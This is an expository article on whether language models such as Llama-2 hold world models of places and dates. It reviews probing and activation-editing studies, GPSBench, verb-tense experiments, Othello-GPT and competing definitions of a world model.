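| α | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
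| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Larger edits mostly give later years, so the later layers respond to these directions. But the answers move in jumps, and editing component 2 can only make Popper's birth year later. Component 1 varies most closely with the birth years in the training data, yet component 5 moves the answer more consistently. One would expect this if the direction that best predicts a date is not always the one the model responds to best.

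The rank correlation measures only whether larger values of $\alpha$ give larger answers, not whether the answers make sense. For the German town of Zittau, the rank correlation was 0.98, although edits along the first population component moved the answer from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The unedited model's answer was 40,000.

Across the test names, the average rank correlation for Llama 2 13B was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model encodes population and longitude less well. Their regressions do not support this, since elevation was by far the hardest property to predict from the activations and longitude was much easier. A probe's accuracy on a property is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit controls that property.

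### Side effects on other properties

If the model has a separate direction for birth years, editing along it should change the model's answers about birth years and closely related facts, such as the year of death, but not about unrelated facts, such as the height of a mountain. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by editing along the direction for one property and asking the model about another.

| Model | Average rank correlation, same property | Average rank correlation, other properties |
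|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, an edit moves unrelated numbers almost as reliably as the one it targets. Heinzerling and Inui think this model may have a general scale from small to large that it converts into years, metres or people depending on the question. They see signs of more specific directions in the larger model, where the gap between targeted and unrelated effects is wider. However, the nine properties that average 0.85 have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so they can't include a longitude score of 0.55. The two sets of figures must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

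Some side effects are expected because the properties are related in reality. People born later usually die later, and editing birth years moved the years of death with a correlation of 0.68. Places at high elevations also tend to have fewer people. But such relationships can hardly explain an average correlation above 0.5 across all pairs of properties.

Heinzerling and Inui ran controls for their regressions but did not compare the edits with pushes along random directions, so the controls do not settle whether the model uses the values that the probe reads. The comparison between properties partly makes up for this, because it shows that a push chosen for one number often changes another.

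All these answers are also single numbers, so an edit could change them by shifting a general scale of large and small numbers. Such a shift would not change the model's answers about which wars Popper lived through or which philosophers could have taught him. If the model used his birth year as a position in time, moving it to 1957 should change those answers too.

### Comparing two people or two places

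Questions that compare two dates come closer to such a test, because the model has to use the dates to answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues asked questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added a multiple of the first PLS component for birth years to the activation at the last token of the second name, and left the first name's activation unchanged. They counted how often the answer changed between yes and no, and compared this with the effect of adding a random direction.

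The PLS direction changed clearly more answers than the random direction for birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, and for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The gap was smaller for latitude, and El-Shangiti and colleagues write that the direction "may not be significant for this attribute".

The latitude result is hard to interpret because Llama 3 could hardly do the task. With the best of ten prompts, it got 56% of latitude comparisons right, compared with about 75% for birth and death years and 50% for guessing. The questions only used places whose latitude the model had already stated correctly to the whole degree, so it could give both latitudes separately and still fail to say which place was further north. A probe could also predict latitude well from its activations. Information can therefore be linearly decodable and available on request without the model using it in a comparison.

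Editing the name's activation no longer had an effect in the second half of the layers. One likely reason is that the model has by then already copied the information it needs from the name to later tokens in the question. If Llama-2 behaves the same way, much of what probes read in its later layers is information the model no longer uses.

The measure used in the comparisons counts every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction. If Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, the answer to whether Cristiano was born first should stay yes when an edit makes Messi younger, and change to no when it makes him several years older. A stricter test would predict each answer from the edited birth year. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not explore how the results depend on the strength of the edit, and a strong enough edit can change answers just by disrupting the model.

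Accuracy on the unedited questions also varied greatly with the wording. Qwen2.5 answered 58% of the birth-year questions correctly with the best prompt, but less than 10% with several others. Guessing would do better than that, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form.

### Coordinates in the models' answers

Behavioural tests can show whether a model's answers reflect knowledge of locations as detailed as a probe suggests, but not which activations the model uses. In *GPSBench*, all 14 models named the right country for a pair of coordinates far more often than the right city, and even the best got fewer than a quarter of the cities right. When a model got the city wrong, it still got the country right in 80% of cases.

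GPT-5.1 calculated the distance between two points from their coordinates with an average error of about 0.1%, but rarely named the right city. Difficulty with strings of digits is therefore not a sufficient explanation. For this model at least, the weak point is the link between coordinates and places.

*GPSBench* also tests whether models can give a place's longitude from its name and latitude. One item asks about a San Diego at about 10° north, which rules out the one in California. The models came within 0.1° of the correct longitude in 8.3% of cases on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 12.4%. That tolerance is about 11 km at the equator, so a model could know roughly where places are and still fail nearly every item.

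Truong, Lau and Qi, who built the benchmark, found that accuracy hardly changed when they shifted the coordinates at random by up to about a kilometre. They take this as evidence of generalized geographic knowledge, because models that had memorized exact coordinates would do worse. But a kilometre is only about 0.01° of latitude, so a model that had memorized which countries go with which whole degrees would be just as robust. At the city level, accuracy was too low (6–9%) to fall much.

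In a smaller test, models wrongly put Toronto further north than Portland, Oregon, presumably because they go by the positions of the countries, and Canada is north of the United States. Portland is at 45.5° north and Toronto at 43.7°. On questions designed to bring out this kind of error, accuracy was 70% without coordinates and 100% when the prompt included them. The whole set has only 22 questions, so the percentages are rough. Llama-2's activations hold some information about where a place lies within its country, but models do not necessarily use such information when they answer.

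### Verb tense and the dates of events

Verb tense offers a way to test a model's use of dates without asking it for a number. English speakers write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the opening "In [year] there" and recorded the tense of the next verb. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the switch from past to present or future came on average within 0.85 years of the end of their training data.

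They then showed that the tense depends on a single direction in OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained this direction so that copying its value from one prompt into another would transfer the tense. For example, copying the value from a prompt about 2060 into one about 1960 should turn "was" into "will". This worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. It did not work with random directions, a randomly initialized model, or prompts without a year, such as "In summary there".

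This is the clearest causal evidence here, but it concerns years that appear in the text as digits. Copying from four-digit numbers unrelated to time also worked, and more than 90% of these copies had the intended effect in the early layers. The direction may therefore reflect the size of the number, like the general scale that Heinzerling and Inui suspected in Llama 2 7B.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether tense follows dates that the model has to recall, by replacing the year with one of 29 events from 2010 to 2028. A typical prompt was "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. If the model retrieved the date and used it as it uses a written year, the past tense should become less likely for events after its training data ended in December 2023. It did not become less likely, and it dominated even for future events in both the 1-billion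 and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, more strongly after training to follow instructions.

Although the test has 29 prompts, only seven of the events fall after 2023, and the model could not have known about some of these, such as the release of a DeepSeek model in 2025. The best evidence comes from four sporting events with dates that organizers had announced before the training data ended. The wording of the prompts also favours the past tense, because people mostly write "During the [event], there" after the event. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not fit a probe to the event names, so we can't tell whether the models lacked the dates or had them but did not use them to choose the tense.

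A model can use a date for one purpose and ignore it for another. A version of OLMo2-1B was trained with a system prompt that named the current year, and the year in the prompt was then changed to values from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the new one in about 94% of cases. But the point at which its verbs switched tense matched the new year in only about 2% of cases and never moved outside the range from 2019 to 2030. The newer Qwen3.5-27B did better, but its verb tense still matched the year in the prompt only 53% of the time, even though it always named that year correctly.

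## Is a readable map and timeline a world model?

Probes can read a rough map and timeline from a language model's activations, and the evidence that models use the dates is stronger than the evidence that they use the locations. Whether this amounts to a world model depends on what the term means. Gurnee and Tegmark made a weaker claim in the published version of their paper than in the first version.

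### How the claim changed

Gurnee announced the paper on X on 4 October 2023, writing that it finds "a literal map of the world" inside the activations of Llama-2. The blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces the announcement. In the abstract of the first version, still on the ICLR website, Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or "a coherent model of the data generating process---a world model", and reported evidence for the world model. They also wrote in that version that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

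In the published abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark are more careful. They now contrast superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and claim only that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They write in the introduction that the representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", and in the discussion they "conjecture, but do not show" that a causal world model builds on them. The caption of the figure with the maps still uses the old wording, "spatial and temporal world models".

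A dynamic model represents how things change, and a causal model represents what would happen if something were different. A list of coordinates represents neither. It gives the position of Lyon, but not how long a journey from there to Geneva takes or how a new railway line would change that time.

### The argument for a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether language models learn a large collection of unrelated correlations or a compact model of the process that produced the text. They argue for the compact model, citing the accuracy of the linear probes, how well the probes carry over between types of entity, and single neurons that track dates and places.

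The conclusion also assumes that word correlations alone would not produce the same results. The neurons are good evidence that the probe did not create the signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is more than word correlations, because a neuron trained to predict text could respond to the vocabulary of a region or a decade.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about language models, replied to the first version of the paper. He did not doubt the results but argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Texts mention Dallas and Austin together because both are in Texas, so a system can learn roughly where they are from the words that appear near them. He pointed to studies from 2009 and 2017 that had already recovered geography from text. He also argued that something counts as a model only if a system can use it for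 other purposes, such as navigation or robotics.

His doubt that language models do better than the older methods has not held up, because Llama-2-7B located places much more precisely than any of the static vectors in Barenholtz's comparison. The point about use is much stronger.

Marcus quotes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, his co-author on *Rebooting AI*. The paper's maps put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis would ask the model for the distance between one of these cities and a city that the map places correctly. If the answer does not match the distance on the probe's map, he would conclude that the model isn't using the map.

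Suppose a probe placed Boston halfway between the city in Massachusetts and the town of the same name in Lincolnshire, England. That point is in the middle of the Atlantic, about 2,600 km from London, while Boston, Massachusetts, is about 5,300 km from London. If the language model used the probe's position to work out the distance from London to Boston, it would answer about 2,600 km. Davis expects that it would not give this answer.

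However, a correct answer would not settle the matter, because the probe could be making the mistake. The activation might contain enough information to tell the two Bostons apart, even if a single linear rule fitted to tens of thousands of places predicts a location between them. Editing the activation would be a better test, but the edits to latitude described earlier had little more effect than random ones.

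Davis also notes that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that it closes into a circle. But that scale comes from the researchers' labels. Probes for the sine and cosine of longitude would test directly whether the model represents longitude as a circle.

### Barenholtz's narrower point

Barenholtz argues only that decoding cannot settle the question. For a probe's success to be evidence of a world model rather than word associations, the associations alone should not be enough for the probe to succeed. His results with static vectors suggest that they largely are enough.

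Barenholtz supports this by applying the same test to claims unrelated to geography. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in 25 open models that separates sentences about pain from similar sentences about other things, such as fear. When Barenholtz used averaged word vectors instead, a pain sentence scored higher than a control sentence in 85–88% of pairs, compared with 91–100% for the language models. Averaged word vectors also picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of short stories that another language model had written under instructions not to name the emotion. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

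He recommends that researchers report what kind of advantage a model has over static vectors, as well as how large it is. Associations already sort places by country, so doing that better is more of the same. Placing one country correctly relative to a distant one, or ordering places within a country, would be closer to what a map provides.

He limits his claims to the probe results and excludes the other evidence for a world model, which comes from neurons, prompting experiments, tests across entity types and interventions. But associations could also explain why probes work across entity types, since texts about a Kenyan lake and a Kenyan city share much of their vocabulary.

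### A definition based on probing

The three positions partly differ because they use different standards. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, a 2025 paper, notes that the term has no precise definition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) observes that it "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test, and it fits probing experiments closely. They split a network into two parts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and look for a simplified copy of the world in the activations between them. The activations contain a world model if

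$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

where the small circle means that one function takes the result of the next as its input. The table gives the meaning of each symbol for the probe that predicts when Dante died.

| Symbol | General meaning | For Dante's year of death |
|---|---|---|
| α | how the world produces the input | people write about Dante under his name |
| f₁ | the network's first part | the layers up to the one the probe reads |
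| g | a simple function of the activations | the linear probe |
| φ₁ | a simple function of the world | looking up his year of death |

The equation holds if reading the year from the activation gives the same answer as looking it up. Exact agreement is unrealistic, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation. They don't specify how good it must be, but think that doing much better than chance can be evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour. On this basic definition, Llama-2 has a rough world model of dates and places. The map can be static because they do not require a world model to predict the results of actions.

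They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the input itself. They use Gurnee and Tegmark's result to show how hard this is to establish. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of geography, so they think "more work would be needed" before anyone can call the map in Llama-2 learned.

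Whether Llama-2 meets this condition depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the name, a good part of the map is learned, because a probe on the embeddings of the name's tokens is much less accurate than one on later layers. If the input is the word statistics of the whole training text, most of the map was already in the data, since probes on static entity vectors achieve most of the same accuracy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have the second case in mind, since their example is a network that takes co-occurrence vectors as input. But Llama-2 receives a name instead and has to produce the associations from its own weights, so the first reading seems closer to the condition as they state it.

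A world model is "emergent" if the network's task does not force the network to learn it. Llama-2's task does not include predicting latitude, so its map probably qualifies, although the exact definition is stricter and requires that no simple function can recover the world model from the network's output.

A world model is "causal" only if some of the language model's output depends on its content. Dates partly meet this condition, because editing the activation for a person's name changes the birth year the language model gives. The evidence for latitude is much weaker.

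Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems have only this kind. This is consistent with the finding that a model can state the current year correctly but fail to use it when choosing a verb tense.

### A definition based on prediction

A different tradition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to compress what happens in a video game and predict what comes next, then trained a small controller on top of it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formally defines a world model as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states $\rho_0$ and a transition function $T$, which gives the probable next states after an action. A planner can apply $T$ repeatedly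 to simulate a course of action before taking it.

A map of the world gives at most the set of states. For a traveller, the states could be positions, and an action could be "go 500 km east". Given Lyon and that action, the transition function would return a point in north-eastern Italy. No probe result shows that Llama-2 has such a function. Gurnee and Tegmark's phrase "basic ingredients" is accurate on this definition, because a set of states is one of its four parts.

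The formal definition is also very permissive. *From Tokens to States* shows that every language model that writes one token at a time, even one that writes nonsense, satisfies it if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds the token to the text. We therefore learn little about a language model from the fact that it satisfies the definition, unless the states must be states of the world that the text describes.

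Marcus wants a world model to be even more explicit. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he gives the example of a video game, whose programmers write down the maps, the characters' locations and what they carry. By this standard, activations that need a regression to decode them are not a world model, however accurate the probe is.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes a scale between these extremes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. It comes from Jacob Andreas, who orders models by the questions they can answer:

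- A look-up table has a stored answer for each question in a fixed list.
- A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions.
- A simulator that includes gravity can also answer what would happen if the sun were heavier.

Mitchell puts the results on place names at the level of a map, which seems right for what a probe can extract. But she adds that a map is a tool for a user, and that it is unclear what the user would be inside a network. In a probing experiment, the user is the researcher. The map would be the model's own only if later layers used it.

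### Board states in Othello

The standard example of a world model in a network trained on sequences is Othello-GPT, discussed earlier. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), training a transformer on lists of moves from Othello games without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), it did so even in branches of the game that its training had not covered, so it could not have relied on memorized games.

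In Othello, a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, so the colors on the board depend on the whole sequence of moves. The square D4, for example, starts with a white disc. If Black opens with D3, the disc turns black, and if White replies with C3, it turns white again. A fixed vector for the move C3 can't contain the state of D4, because the same move has different effects in different games. A network that tracks the board has to compute it for each game, whereas a language model can recall where Lyon is.

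The interventions on Othello-playing networks are also more informative than those on dates. After Black's opening move, C3 is legal for White only because the disc on D4 is black. If researchers change the activations so that D4 counts as white, a network that uses its representation of the board should stop predicting C3. Kenneth Li and colleagues made such edits and found that the predicted moves followed the rules for the edited board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role. Later work got the same effect by moving activations along directions found by a linear probe.

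*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for a world model: correct behaviour, successful decoding, and edits that change behaviour in the expected way. All three exist for Othello-GPT, but for places only the decoding is strong. Edits to birth years do change the answers, but each tests only one number, whereas editing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board tests whether the network applies the rules of the game to a board it has not reached by playing.

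*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb. Othello-GPT is a small model, with 25 million parameters, and its single task depends on the board at every step. Predicting most text about Dante doesn't require his exact year of death, so training puts much less pressure on a language model to keep that year precise or to make the rest of its processing depend on it.

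### Positions described in a text

Language models offer a closer comparison when the text itself defines the world. Suppose a text says that a cup is to the left of a lamp and a plate is to the left of the cup. The plate is then two places to the left of the lamp, but another text may put it on the right. No article records the position of this plate, so a model that has the position in its activations must have computed it from the sentences.

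In 2025, researchers tested whether models have a spatial world model, which they defined as a structured representation of the locations of separate objects in three-dimensional space. They found a linear subspace (a small set of directions) in the models' activations that corresponded to the objects' positions. They then changed the activations within this subspace to shift the objects' represented positions, and found evidence that the models use the subspace for their predictions.

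Probing for the positions of objects in a described scene is a better test of whether a model can build a layout than probing for famous cities, because the model cannot rely on stored facts. Word associations can still interfere, since lamps usually stand on tables. A probe might also detect the word "left" near an object's name instead of the object's position. The clearest sign of a layout would be relations that the text doesn't state, such as where a plate is relative to a lamp.

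In an earlier experiment by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, a language model received English descriptions of a series of actions in a small world, and its activations held information about the resulting situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this experiment as their example of a local world model. Mitchell suggests that the ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery on Andreas's scale, one step above the map.

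Neither result shows that a model's knowledge of real geography has the same form. A model could build a small layout of a table from the sentences in its prompt but store facts about Lyon and Geneva as separate associations. To test for a connection, researchers could describe an invented town as 100 km north of Lyon and check whether a probe trained on real places puts it there.

### When the statistics mirror geography

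The original question was whether language models learn superficial statistics or a world model, but they may learn both. One theory is that words for nearby places occur together more often. If so, a network that learns these statistics well also learns the layout of the places. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* describes the problem in terms of latent variables, and location could be one of them. On this view, finding a world model in text means finding the variables that explain the text's statistics.

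Defenders of a world model can best reply that the map is a much shorter description than the statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 world places form about 783 million pairs. A table of how often each pair occurs together needs a number for every pair, but the places have only 79,170 coordinates. If frequency depended only on distance, the coordinates and one rule would reproduce the whole table. A network with limited capacity would benefit from learning the coordinates and the rule. Learning them from statistics would not rule out a world model, since people also know the position of most distant cities only from what others have written or drawn.

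The critics' best reply is that text reflects what people choose to write about, which only partly matches geography. London is about three times as far from New York as from Minsk, but English texts surely mention it far more often with New York. A network that learned these statistics perfectly would map public attention, trade and shared language as well as distance. Marcus makes a similar point about search engines. The number of Google results sometimes matches physical facts because people write about the world, but nobody serious thinks Google Search has a model of physics.

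A compact description of the statistics in text is not necessarily a world model. Static entity vectors compress those statistics into 300 numbers per place, and few people would call them a world model, because they include no process that uses the positions. To find out from the vectors which of two villages is further north, a researcher has to fit a probe and compare its two predictions. A language model could in principle make that comparison itself, even for villages that no text has ever mentioned together, although Llama 3 did little better than guessing on such questions.
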